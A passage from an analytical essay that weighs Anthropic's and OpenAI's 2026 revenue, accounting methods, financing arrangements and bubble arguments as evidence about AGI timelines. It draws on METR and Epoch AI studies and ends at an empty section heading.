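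There is less evidence of customers leaving, because Anthropic hasn't had a quarter when sales fell. The closest case is the third quarter of 2026, when growth dropped from 144 to 47 percent. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown partly to the models. He writes that people disliked three successive versions of Claude Opus and that OpenAI's rival model Astra was impressive, though he also mentions claims that usage is usually weak at that time of year. Cheaper new models and contractual discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, which Nolan suggests may reflect competition. A contractor whose costs the government covers has much less reason to lower its price.

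If Mowshowitz is right, customers reacted within months to a product that had fallen behind. But Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the quarter, and growth had been about as slow at the end of 2025, just before it accelerated, so the slowdown may have had little to do with quality. The evidence that customers can switch is clearer. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Spellbook moved because its supplier had become a rival, so its decision shows that switching is practical but isn't evidence of how well Claude reviews contracts.

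### Run rate and recognized revenue

Reports on AI companies often give a run rate, which is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a full year. Recognized revenue is what a company has earned over a period under accounting rules. When a company is growing fast, its run rate can be much higher than its recognized revenue for the past year.

Suppose a company earns $1 million in January, $2 million in February, and so on up to $12 million in December. Its recognized revenue for the year is $78 million. Its run rate in December is $12 million times twelve, or $144 million. The run rate fairly describes how big the company has become, but the company will earn $144 million next year only if sales hold at the December level.

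Anthropic's own figures for 2025 show about the same gap between run rate and recognized revenue. It recognized $4.6 billion in revenue that year and ended it with a run rate of $9 billion. Sacra puts the run rate at $65 billion in July 2026 and $80 billion at the end of October. Four times the third quarter's recognized revenue is $68 billion, between those two figures, so the run rates are consistent with what Anthropic reported to the regulator.

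Comparing the companies with each other is harder because they count sales through cloud providers differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer spends a dollar on Claude through a cloud partner, Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and records the partner's share as an expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of partner sales, roughly 20 cents per dollar. If each company sold $10 billion directly and $10 billion through partners, Anthropic would report $20 billion and OpenAI $12 billion. Accounting rules allow both methods. The difference affects which company looks bigger but has much less effect on how fast either appears to grow.

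### How fast the two leading companies are growing

Anthropic could be an exception, but its main rival, OpenAI, has also grown quickly. In *An update on AI’s most important number*, published in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, You and Bye (2026) estimate that OpenAI's run rate rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later. The two companies' combined run rate, which excludes the effect of customers switching between them, tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. You and Bye write that it is extremely rare for a technology company with more than $1 billion in revenue to double that revenue in a year.

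You and Bye think this growth might not last. One explanation they consider is that companies rushed to adopt AI coding tools once these became widely useful in late 2025. Something similar happened when ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, to about $1 billion a year in 2023, and then tripled in 2024. In that case, growth would slow again once most potential customers had coding tools, unless better models opened up other kinds of work. Anthropic warned investors that it did not expect to keep growing at comparable rates, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

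The two companies' combined revenue is still only about a thousandth of the world economy. If it tripled every year, You and Bye calculate, it would match today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but they argue that either growth slows within that time or AI will have reshaped the economy, so each further year of tripling would be evidence for the second possibility. As an argument from sales to AGI, this is better than pointing to current revenue, but it depends on growth that hasn't happened yet.

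Anthropic has also beaten at least one of its own forecasts. Fortune (2025) reported in December that the company had told investors its run rate could reach $70 billion by 2028, and it passed that level in 2026. The missile shields and lasers in Lin's study mostly fell short of their backers' predictions. Anthropic's record is some reason to trust its judgment about demand for its products. However, the forecast was about sales, and a company can look good by choosing a target it expects to beat.

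### Free users

According to Sacra, ChatGPT had more than one billion weekly users in August 2026, and Google's Gemini app passed one billion monthly users in the same month. The weekly count is stricter because it leaves out people who open the app only occasionally. Adding the two figures would double-count people who use both apps.

Critics can fairly object that people who use a free chatbot risk very little. Someone who asks for a recipe and gets a bad one loses an hour and some ingredients. If they come back next week, the chatbot is probably better than whatever else was free and convenient, but it may not be worth what it costs to run. OpenAI pays to run the free version of ChatGPT and has begun testing advertisements in it. Advertisers' spending would reflect the value of these users' attention rather than the value of the answers.

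The commercial-origin reply rests on paying customers, so it does not need to count free users. Emarketer forecasts that 36.6 percent of American internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4 percent Gemini and 5.4 percent Claude, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. Yet by August Anthropic's revenue run rate was well above OpenAI's, though some of the difference comes from how Anthropic counts cloud sales. A billion users is therefore weak evidence of what AI is worth, and revenue from paying customers is better evidence.

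### Buying from fear of falling behind

A harder objection to answer is that businesses may buy AI because their competitors are buying it. An executive who wrongly declines to spend money on AI could lose their job, while one who spends it and gets little in return will have made the same mistake as many others. If most executives reason this way, thousands of buyers are not judging independently, and their purchases reflect the mood of corporate boards more than the value of the product.

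Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described American companies in June as suffering from "sticker shock" over their AI bills. The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

Renewals and rising use are a partial answer. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on use, so the company would earn little from a frightened customer that signed a contract, announced it, and let the accounts sit idle. Customers have to keep finding work for Claude, and the retention figure suggests that they found much more of it over the year. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47 percent in the quarter after the June complaints, although worries about cost may have slowed its growth.

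However, customers can use AI without benefiting from it. Managers can tell employees to use it whether or not it helps them. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, can also run up a large bill on work that nobody needed. Customers may keep paying even if they can't measure any gain.

The amounts are also small for large companies. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. According to Fried, they spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. Fried quotes an analyst who takes such figures as a sign that there is much room to grow. But a company spending that little has less reason to check what it gets than one spending a tenth of its budget, and it could go on paying for years out of fear alone, as a cheap form of insurance.

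Customers also haven't had long to change their minds. Anthropic earned about four-fifths of its revenue for the twelve months to September 2026 in the last six months, so many companies have not yet gone through an annual budget review at close to their current spending. Future Combat Systems also had rising budgets and committed participants in its first few years. But Anthropic's customers can cut their spending without waiting for a defense secretary to intervene, and a year or two of renewals at today's prices would be much better evidence that they don't want to.

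## The case that private markets inflate claims too

Programmers who use Claude can see whether it fixes their code, but nobody can check a forecast of AGI by using it. Investors have to judge the forecast, and their money helps pay for data centers years before customers fill them. Some critics of the commercial-origin reply argue that private funding based on such forecasts leaves as much room for exaggeration as Pentagon funding ever did, because founders, investors and suppliers can all profit from a forecast long before anyone knows whether it was right.

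### Who gains from talk of AGI

Lindsay, a security scholar at Georgia Tech, finds motives to oversell AGI in both industry and government. He calls much of the talk "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth. AI companies gain because AGI is the best possible reason to build data centers. If it could solve every other scientific problem, no other project would be worth as much. Defense contractors and the offices that buy weapons gain because fear that China or Russia will win the race helps them sell AI systems to the government.

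Frightening forecasts can also serve companies' interests. AI companies have called for safety regulation of AGI, which Lindsay thinks would make it harder for new firms to compete with them. He compares AGI with cyberwarfare, where people exaggerate the danger of a catastrophic attack and neglect espionage, which is duller but far more common.

The amounts at stake are also much larger than in the weapons programs. Lindsay cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that investment in American data centers will reach $3 trillion by 2029, while the Navy spent about $500 million on its rail gun. A founder who exaggerates may become a billionaire, a much larger reward than the budget a program manager may keep by exaggerating.

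These motives are a reason to discount what the companies say, but they don't show that it is false. Lindsay treats hopeful and frightening forecasts alike as salesmanship, so on his view almost nothing an AI company said about AGI could count as evidence either way. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, quotes the company's prospectus as promising an "age of miracles" and warning of "existential risks to society". Both could be advertising, but the warning may also be there because lawyers have companies list every danger they can think of, so that investors can't complain later.

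Lindsay puts the chance of AGI at about zero for a separate reason. He argues that computers have no stake in the world and so can't supply the judgment that people do. Someone could accept his account of motives and still think AGI likely. He also wrote in November 2025 that AI was probably in the "mania phase" of a bubble and that a crash might not be far away. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, and in November the company listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. This doesn't refute him, because he was thinking of the next few years and a mania can last a while.

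### How founders, investors and rivals inflate a forecast

A founder who wants to raise money has to tell investors what the company could become. If it might build AGI, a small change in how likely investors think that is can greatly change what they will pay. Suppose they think an AI company will be worth $100 billion if it only ever sells useful tools, and $10 trillion if it builds AGI first. If they give AGI a 1 percent chance, the company is worth $199 billion to them. If they give it a 10 percent chance, the company is worth $1.09 trillion. A founder who persuades them to move from 1 percent to 10 has multiplied the company's value more than fivefold without improving the product.

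The founder may be sincere. Investors choose among many founders, and those with the boldest forecasts offer the largest possible returns, so an optimist can raise money more easily than someone equally able but more cautious. A high valuation is also poor evidence that AGI is near, because the investors who pay $1.09 trillion in this example think there is a 90 percent chance that the company will not build it.

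Securities law only partly restrains founders' claims once they sell shares to the public. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus added a warning about AI speeding up its own development. The company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. Investors can sue over a false revenue figure, but they would struggle to prove that a prediction hedged with "may" was false.

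Investors can also profit from a forecast they don't believe, by selling to someone who does. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion little more than a year later, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). An investor who bought at the lower price and thought the company was worth $200 billion could have made a large profit by selling at the higher one. While a company is private, people who think it is overpriced can do little except refuse to buy. Once its shares trade on an exchange, these pessimists can borrow shares, sell them, and profit if the price falls, which gives them more influence over the price.

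Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026. They closed that day 17 percent above the offer price, even though American stock indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). One day of trading can't show whether the earlier private investors were right.

But Anthropic's valuation has grown more slowly than its sales. In March 2025 it was about 40 times the company's annualized revenue for that quarter. On the same measure, the $965 billion valuation was about 21 times revenue, and the $1.5 trillion debut valuation reported in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) was about 22 times. So investors were paying roughly half as much for each dollar of sales as they had twenty months earlier. The price may still be too high, but growing enthusiasm alone can't explain why it rose.

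Companies that fear missing out can make a technology look more promising than they believe it is, just by spending on it. Suppose a cloud company could spend $100 billion on data centers and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI will transform its industry. If that happens and the company hasn't built them, it will lose business worth $1 trillion. Its expected loss from staying out is $200 billion, so it should spend the $100 billion even though it thinks the money will probably be wasted. If four companies reason this way, outsiders will see $400 billion of spending and may conclude that the industry is confident. The companies may also alarm one another, since each can take its rivals' spending as a sign that they know something it doesn't.

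Company accounts don't separate spending driven by this fear from spending driven by ordinary competition, so it is hard to say how much the fear explains. Some of the spending is plainly a response to customer demand. *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic needed more computing than it had expected in the third quarter of 2026 and paid a premium for it. The company normally reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

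### Circular financing

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 in an AI lab, and the lab spends the $10 on computing from the cloud company, which costs the cloud company $6 to provide. Later, a new investor buys shares in the lab at twice the price the cloud company paid.

| Event | What the supplier books | What the lab books |
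|---|---|---|
| Supplier buys $10 of new shares in the lab | $10 less cash, and shares worth $10 | $10 more cash, but no revenue |
| Lab spends the $10 on computing | $10 of revenue and $6 of costs, so a $4 profit | $10 of expenses |
| New investor pays twice as much per share | $10 gain on its shares | The new investor's cash, but no revenue |

By the end, the supplier has reported $10 of sales and $14 of profit. Yet it has $6 less cash than when it started, and nobody outside the circle has bought anything from either company. If the lab then fails, the supplier has to write off shares it had valued at $20, leaving it with an overall loss of $6, the amount it spent providing the computing.

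The arrangement looks much better if the lab uses the computing to serve customers who pay it $15, because the supplier has then helped a promising customer pay for its first order. A tractor maker does much the same when it lends a farmer the price of a tractor, and nobody objects if the harvest covers the loan. Whether the deal was sound depends on the lab's outside customers, but the supplier reports its sales before those customers have paid.

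Circular financing inflates the supplier's revenue rather than the lab's, so it does little to weaken the evidence from Anthropic's own sales. But it could lead someone to count the same money twice, by citing the supplier's sales as proof of demand for AI and the lab's funding as separate proof of investors' confidence.

Amazon's dealings with Anthropic resemble the example. By June 2026 Amazon had invested about $13 billion in Anthropic and had agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, according to Nolan. Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years. In the first quarter of 2026 Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains from its stake. In the second quarter it recorded upward adjustments of about $50.5 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, an investor-research page that quotes Amazon's quarterly report. Amazon raised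 the value of its shares because new investors had paid a higher price for theirs, not because it had sold its own for that much.

Other suppliers have similar ties. In April 2026 Google agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, most of it only if Anthropic reached certain milestones. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that about 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, roughly what it spends on serving customers, went to Microsoft, another of its investors.

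However, the suppliers' investments cover only part of what the labs have promised to spend. If Amazon invested the full $33 billion, that would cover at most a third of what Anthropic has committed to spend with it. Google's $40 billion is also about a third of the $121.3 billion Anthropic has committed to Google's cloud. The rest has to come from customers or other investors, so most of the promised spending isn't the suppliers' own money coming back to them.

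### Anthropic's sales through its investors

Anthropic made about $8 billion in sales, nearly half of its total, through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft in the first half of 2026. The three companies also invest in Anthropic, compete with it and supply its computing. Anthropic pays them about 16 percent of the price when it sells through them, according to a Reuters analysis cited in KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*. Fried notes that the cloud companies therefore earn money twice, from this fee and from the computing they provide.

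If a bank spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic books $100 of revenue and pays Amazon about $16. Anthropic may then pay Amazon again for the computing that answers the bank's questions. The bank is spending its own money and can stop buying, so its $100 is still some evidence that Claude is useful, even though the payments to Amazon can make the sale look like circular financing.

Amazon has an unusual number of reasons to want Claude to sell well on its marketplace. It earns a fee on each sale and may rent out more computing. Its stake in Anthropic also gains value if Anthropic's growth attracts new investors at a higher price. So Anthropic's sales through Amazon may partly reflect how hard Amazon promotes Claude. A defense contractor would be in a similar position if it owned part of the company whose missile it was recommending to the Pentagon.

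### Anthropic's computing commitments

By early November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend about $895.4 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo. It will spend the money over roughly two decades. Google and the chip designer Broadcom account for nearly a third, and Deutscher reports that deals with Amazon, Oracle and SpaceX are each worth more than $100 billion. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports that a draft prospectus in late September had shown $518 billion in computing commitments, which Anthropic largely could not cancel.

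Spread evenly over twenty years, $895.4 billion is about $45 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. The commitments are plausible for a company of its present size, but they leave little room for a fall in sales, since Anthropic also has to pay its employees and its cloud partners. The payments also won't be even. Fried reports that SpaceX alone could receive up to $3.1 billion a month, or about $37 billion a year, although either side can cancel that deal with 90 days' notice.

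Anthropic's sales are good evidence about its products because customers are free to leave, but that freedom also makes its computing commitments risky. Anthropic has to make minimum payments for years on much of its computing, whether or not it uses the capacity. If customers moved to a cheaper model, Anthropic would have far less revenue but still owe many of the same bills.

Anthropic's managers have backed their forecast with contractual commitments, which is more than most people who predict AGI have done. But some of the money they are risking may be other people's. If demand collapses, shareholders and suppliers will bear much of the loss, as taxpayers did when the Army's plans failed. The contracts also don't show that the managers expect AGI, since steady growth in today's business could use a great deal of computing.

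### Why Anthropic's losses look so large

Anthropic had a net loss of about $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but its operating loss, the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue, was only about $1.3 billion. A net loss also includes gains and losses on financing, and nearly all of Anthropic's net loss came from a type of loan called a convertible note.

The holder of a convertible note can exchange it for shares instead of taking repayment in cash. Suppose an investor lends a company $10 and can convert the loan into shares now worth $10. If the shares double in value, the investor's claim is worth $20. A company that reports its notes at their current value must then record a $10 loss, even though it has paid out no cash and its business may be doing well.

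In the first half of 2026, this charge accounted for $72.4 billion of an $80.7 billion net loss, according to Nolan's October report. The operating loss for those six months was $693 million. In the third quarter, the net loss was $23.3 billion, again mostly because of the notes, and Nolan puts the operating loss at $567 million. Anthropic reported these net losses largely because investors had come to think it was worth more.

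The charge does mean something, because noteholders who convert will own part of the company that would otherwise have belonged to other shareholders. But it doesn't indicate that Anthropic spends far more than it earns. The business generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year. Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations and was smaller than the $5 billion it spent on short-term computing.

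The net loss and the operating loss are both weak evidence of whether people oversell AI. Citing the $104 billion net loss as proof that Anthropic's business doesn't work misreads the accounts. The operating loss is small, but much of the $895.4 billion will become an expense only in later years.

### OpenAI's revised revenue figure

In September 2026, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $70 billion. On October 8, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors the figure was almost $50 billion. The $20 billion gap came from a difference in accounting, not a loss of sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that the higher number was an attempt to match Anthropic's method, which includes the cloud partners' share of sales, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

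Share prices fell anyway, and the Nasdaq lost 1.25 percent that day, its worst since mid-August, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, fell 8 percent; Oracle, which has large contracts with OpenAI, fell 5.5 percent; and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 2.9 percent. The market had opened lower before the report appeared, so the news didn't cause the whole decline. But investors treat annualized revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic as the clearest signal of demand for AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*, and many had misunderstood it.

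The episode supports the view that markets inflate claims too. OpenAI gave investors a flattering number for a defensible reason, and the number spread without the explanation it needed. Similarly, the Pentagon accurately reported a hit in the 1984 missile test but didn't tell Congress that engineers had made the target easier to see.

Investors and reporters corrected the figure for OpenAI's revenue within weeks, however, while the public waited ten years for a reliable account of the missile test. Epoch AI's estimate for August, a little over $40 billion, was also consistent with the lower figure. Private markets spread the mistake, but they also gave many people a reason to find it. That self-interest is less useful for checking a forecast of AGI, because no financial accounts can yet show whether the forecast is right.

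### The revenue needed by 2030

Hyperscalers are companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large cloud data centers. In a September 2026 analysis, the economists Jared Bernstein, who chaired President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ryan Cummings estimated that these companies need between $13 trillion and $18 trillion in revenue over ten years to justify their spending on AI infrastructure.

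Several other analysts had worked on the same problem, and Callum Williams of The Economist compared their estimates. *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) reports that these estimates imply a need for $2.4 trillion to $3.0 trillion a year in added AI revenue by 2030. That is five to six times what the companies now make from AI, even on a generous count. Bernstein and Cummings conclude that the industry is in a financial bubble.

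Bernstein and Cummings call the work speculative and list the main judgments it requires. Analysts must choose a discount rate, which is the yearly return investors demand for waiting and taking risk. They must also judge how quickly data centers and chips lose value, how much tax the companies will pay, and whether revenue will arrive early or late.

These choices can change the answer a lot. Suppose a company spends $100 on chips and its investors want a 10 percent return. If the chips last six years, they have to bring in about $23 a year after running costs. If newer chips make them obsolete after four years, they have to bring in about $32 a year, nearly 40 percent more. The estimates agree closely, but analysts who start from the same spending plans and similar assumptions could all be wrong together.

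A common reply is that Amazon, Uber and Tesla also lost money for years before they succeeded. Bernstein and Cummings answer that the AI companies' losses are much larger. They calculate that in 2025 Anthropic lost $1.76 for every dollar of revenue and OpenAI lost $1.60, more than double Uber's rate in 2016 and more than five times Amazon's in 1999. But Anthropic's public filing, which appeared three weeks after their post, shows an operating loss of about four cents per dollar of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. That seriously weakens their argument about Anthropic's losses, but it is little evidence about OpenAI or the hyperscalers.

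Optimists can also point to how fast AI sales are growing. AI revenue would have to grow 50 to 57 percent a year to increase five- or sixfold in four years. The combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. If growth near that pace continued and spread to the rest of the industry, companies could reach the target early. But the two labs started from a small base, and Anthropic has told investors not to expect comparable growth.

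The size of the market is a harder problem for the optimists. Fried quotes the technology analyst Ben Bajarin, who thinks AI companies are still at an early stage because businesses outside China spend almost $1.5 trillion a year on enterprise software. Even if AI companies replaced all of that software at the same price, they would fall well short of $2.4 trillion, the lowest estimate of the revenue they need. They would have to make up the difference from consumers and advertisers, or persuade businesses to pay for AI with money they now spend on wages.

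So the hyperscalers' current sales can't justify their spending on data centers, which makes sense only if AI soon does much more of people's work than it does today. That wouldn't require AGI, since narrower tools could also replace a lot of labor. Citing the spending as evidence for this forecast would be circular, because the spending is justified only if the forecast is right.

Bernstein and Cummings don't rule out success. Cummings expects somebody to eventually make trillions of dollars in profit from AI, but not soon enough to justify the present investment. Both also worry that open-source models, which anyone can use for free, will take business from the labs. Large firms such as AT&T are shifting some of their work to these models. If the labs lost many customers this way, the hyperscalers would rent out less computing, and their stakes in the labs would be worth less.

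### Three meanings of "bubble"

People who call AI a bubble may mean that AI stocks are overpriced, that companies have built more data centers than customers will need, or that the technology doesn't do what its makers claim.

A toll bridge can have any of these problems separately. Investors who pay $100 for a share when future tolls justify only $50 will lose money, even if drivers cross the bridge every day. If another company builds a second bridge beside it and there is only enough traffic for one, the owners will struggle, but both bridges will still carry cars. The engineers have failed only if the bridge can't hold the traffic they promised.

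Anthropic's shares could be overpriced even if Claude works as well as its customers think. If the company eventually keeps 20 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, investors at its debut paid about 110 times what it would earn at that margin on its present sales, so they need those sales to multiply. If revenue only doubled and then stopped growing, Anthropic would be a huge and useful business, but many shareholders would probably lose money.

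Companies could also end up with too many data centers if the technology improves. If engineers found a way to run the same models with a tenth of the computing, customers would pay less for the same service, but some data centers might stand idle. Anthropic does not have this problem yet. It spent $5 billion in the third quarter on expensive short-notice capacity because it had too little computing. A glut is more likely in a few years, when companies have finished the data centers they are now planning.

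Bernstein and Cummings make the same distinction. They argue that AI is a financial bubble, but write that this doesn't make them doubt its potential to transform much of the economy. Investors also misjudged the price or timing of useful technologies in some earlier booms.

The old weapons mostly failed in the third sense. The rail gun's barrel wore out, and a C-130 could not carry the Army's armored vehicles far enough. So evidence that AI shares are overpriced, or that companies have ordered too many chips, doesn't put AI in the same class. But it weakens the reply that AI's commercial origin sets it apart, because investors who overpay for shares or build too many data centers aren't a reliable check on forecasts of AGI.

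A crash could still delay AGI even if nothing is wrong with the technology. Labs that depend on more and more computing would have to slow down if investors stopped paying for it, and forecasts that assumed continued funding would turn out too early. Lindsay thinks a financial crisis set off by a rapid retreat from AI could be more dangerous for global security than any sudden leap in machine intelligence.

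## The case that sales prove usefulness but not AGI

AGI could still be decades away even if AI shares are fairly priced and customers use all the capacity of every data center. Some critics of the commercial-origin reply accept the sales figures and agree that frontier AI is useful, but deny that this is much evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### AI as normal technology

Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give the fullest version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean that people use AI and gradually absorb it, and that it is not "a separate species" that might become superintelligent and act on its own. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean minor. They describe today's AI, predict its foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. Sales bear mostly on the description. A reader could agree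 that AI was a normal technology in 2026 and still expect it to stop being one by 2030.

The prediction relies on a distinction between invention, innovation and diffusion. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, uses a new language model as an example. Training the model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. A lab can release a better model overnight, but a firm that wants to rely on it has to decide who checks the work, who is liable for mistakes and what to charge for work that used to take an hour and now takes ten minutes. Very capable models could therefore take decades to change the economy.

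In slides for a World Bank talk on the essay, Narayanan points to a "big gap between models and products" and argues that testing a model doesn't show whether the products built on it are useful. The gap also makes it risky to infer from a product's usefulness that the underlying model is generally capable. Pocket calculators sold in huge numbers because they did arithmetic better than people, but companies still needed accountants.

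AI has spread very quickly and reached most large companies, but it seems to have transformed few of them. Even the large companies that use Claude spend a tiny share of their budgets on it, so most probably haven't reorganized around it. Similarly, many early factories replaced a steam engine with an electric motor but kept the old layout, and the large gains came when owners redesigned the building.

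If this defense treats slow adoption as support for the thesis and fast adoption as merely shallow, it is hard to see what could refute the thesis. Its supporters would be more persuasive if they said in advance what pace of change would prove them wrong.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor noted a surge of interest in their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some users. They found this strange, because one product release is little evidence about the path of a whole technology. The same caution should apply to one excellent quarter at Anthropic. Kapoor's view had changed little by November 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that he welcomed a move toward more creative tests of AI and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

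### Security writers who accept useful AI

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) responded to Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI by 2027. Kannegieter argued that models far short of AGI could help doctors diagnose patients and propagandists make deepfakes, but that AGI would also require models to reason about new situations and stop inventing facts. Kannegieter added that labs might run out of good training data before achieving this.

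Invented facts are a bigger problem in long tasks because errors accumulate. A research assistant that makes something up and then builds on it can ruin the whole project. If a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it has a 36 percent chance of completing twenty steps without a mistake. At 99 percent, it has an 82 percent chance. So a model could be reliable enough to sell for short tasks and still be nearly useless for long ones, and a small improvement in reliability could suddenly make long tasks possible.

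Much of Kannegieter's technical evidence is now out of date. For example, Kannegieter said models could write code but failed when asked for a simple adjustment. By November 2026, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted the same coding tasks in tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Kannegieter was right that AI could be valuable without being AGI, but lists of what models can't do have tended to go out of date.

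*Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls AGI an "arbitrary term" and recommends that policymakers concentrate instead on how people deploy and adopt AI. Horowitz and Kahn give much the same advice. It is sensible for an official choosing software for next year, but one deciding whether to prepare for a rival's AGI still needs some estimate of when it might arrive.

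A profit-based definition of AGI has little to do with matching people at cognitive tasks. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, notes that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can create $100 billion in profits. Strong enough sales would prove AGI by that standard, but companies have made profits of that size from oil and phones.

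### How far strong sales should move a forecast

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change someone's beliefs. It multiplies the initial probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then scales the results so they add up to 100 percent.

Suppose a defense official in 2023 saw three possibilities: AGI might arrive soon, AI might be useful without leading to AGI soon, or AI might be largely useless, like a weapon that never works. The official then learns that sales have been very strong. The numbers in this table are illustrative.

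| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of strong sales if true | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | 20% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 37.5% |
| Useful but not AGI | 40% | 0.70 | 0.28 | 58.3% |
| Largely empty | 40% | 0.05 | 0.02 | 4.2% |

The products add up to 0.48, and dividing each by 0.48 gives the last column. Strong sales nearly eliminate the possibility that AI is largely empty. They do little to distinguish AGI soon from useful AI without AGI, because both would probably produce strong sales. The official thought AGI soon was 0.50 times as likely as useful AI without AGI before seeing the sales, and 0.64 times as likely afterwards.

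Yet the probability of AGI soon has almost doubled, from 20 to 37.5 percent. Most of this increase comes from ruling out the empty case, which shifts its 40 percent to the other cases. If strong sales had been as likely with useful AI as with AGI soon, at 0.70 each, the probability of AGI soon would still have risen to about 32 percent. A defender of the commercial-origin reply can fairly tell this official to take AGI more seriously than before.

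The same news should have much less effect on someone who already believed AI was useful. Without the empty case, and with the other two in the same proportion, the probability of AGI soon starts at 33 percent, and strong sales raise it to 39 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor never thought AI was empty, so Anthropic's revenue gives them little reason to change their minds.

Repeating the calculation each time a company reports good results would count much of the same evidence again, because next quarter's sales will come mostly from the same customers buying the same kind of help. Sales would become stronger evidence if they grew in a way that merely useful products seldom do. Suppose three more years of tripling sales had a 50 percent chance if AGI were coming soon and a 5 percent chance if it weren't. That growth would raise the odds of AGI soon from 0.64 to 6.4, or a probability of about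 87 percent. This is the reasoning behind You and Bye's argument about continued tripling.

### What customers gain

Sales show what buyers think a product is worth, and buyers can be wrong. METR demonstrated this in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well. It randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. AI made them 19 percent slower, a result also reported in *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a summary of the group's work. Yet the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20 percent faster. They could check whether the code ran but not how long the same task would have taken without AI.

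Models have improved a great deal since. In a pilot experiment described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a model-training script. METR gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6, again at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a large gain between two models released in the same year, and it helps explain why customers pay for upgrades. But nobody in the experiment worked without AI, so it doesn't show how much either model helps overall. It also covered only one task, which had an easily measured goal.

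Companies seem to gain less than such experiments might suggest. In the Bain survey, 40 percent of companies reported cost savings below 10 percent, according to Axios. Bain took this as a disappointment, but even a small saving can exceed what a company spends on AI. A company that spends 0.1 percent of its costs on AI and saves 1 percent gets back ten times what it paid. The survey also relies on managers' reports, and managers may be no better than METR's developers at judging their gains. Cost savings don't include the benefit of producing more or better work for the same money.

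Some revenue reflects no gain for the customer. A consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month.

Epoch AI tested six models on its own work, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Customers can still get a lot of value from an assistant that falls below that standard if it is cheap and someone checks its work. This is roughly what we would expect to see if AI is useful but not AGI, but an early stage on the way to AGI would probably look the same.

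### METR's time horizons

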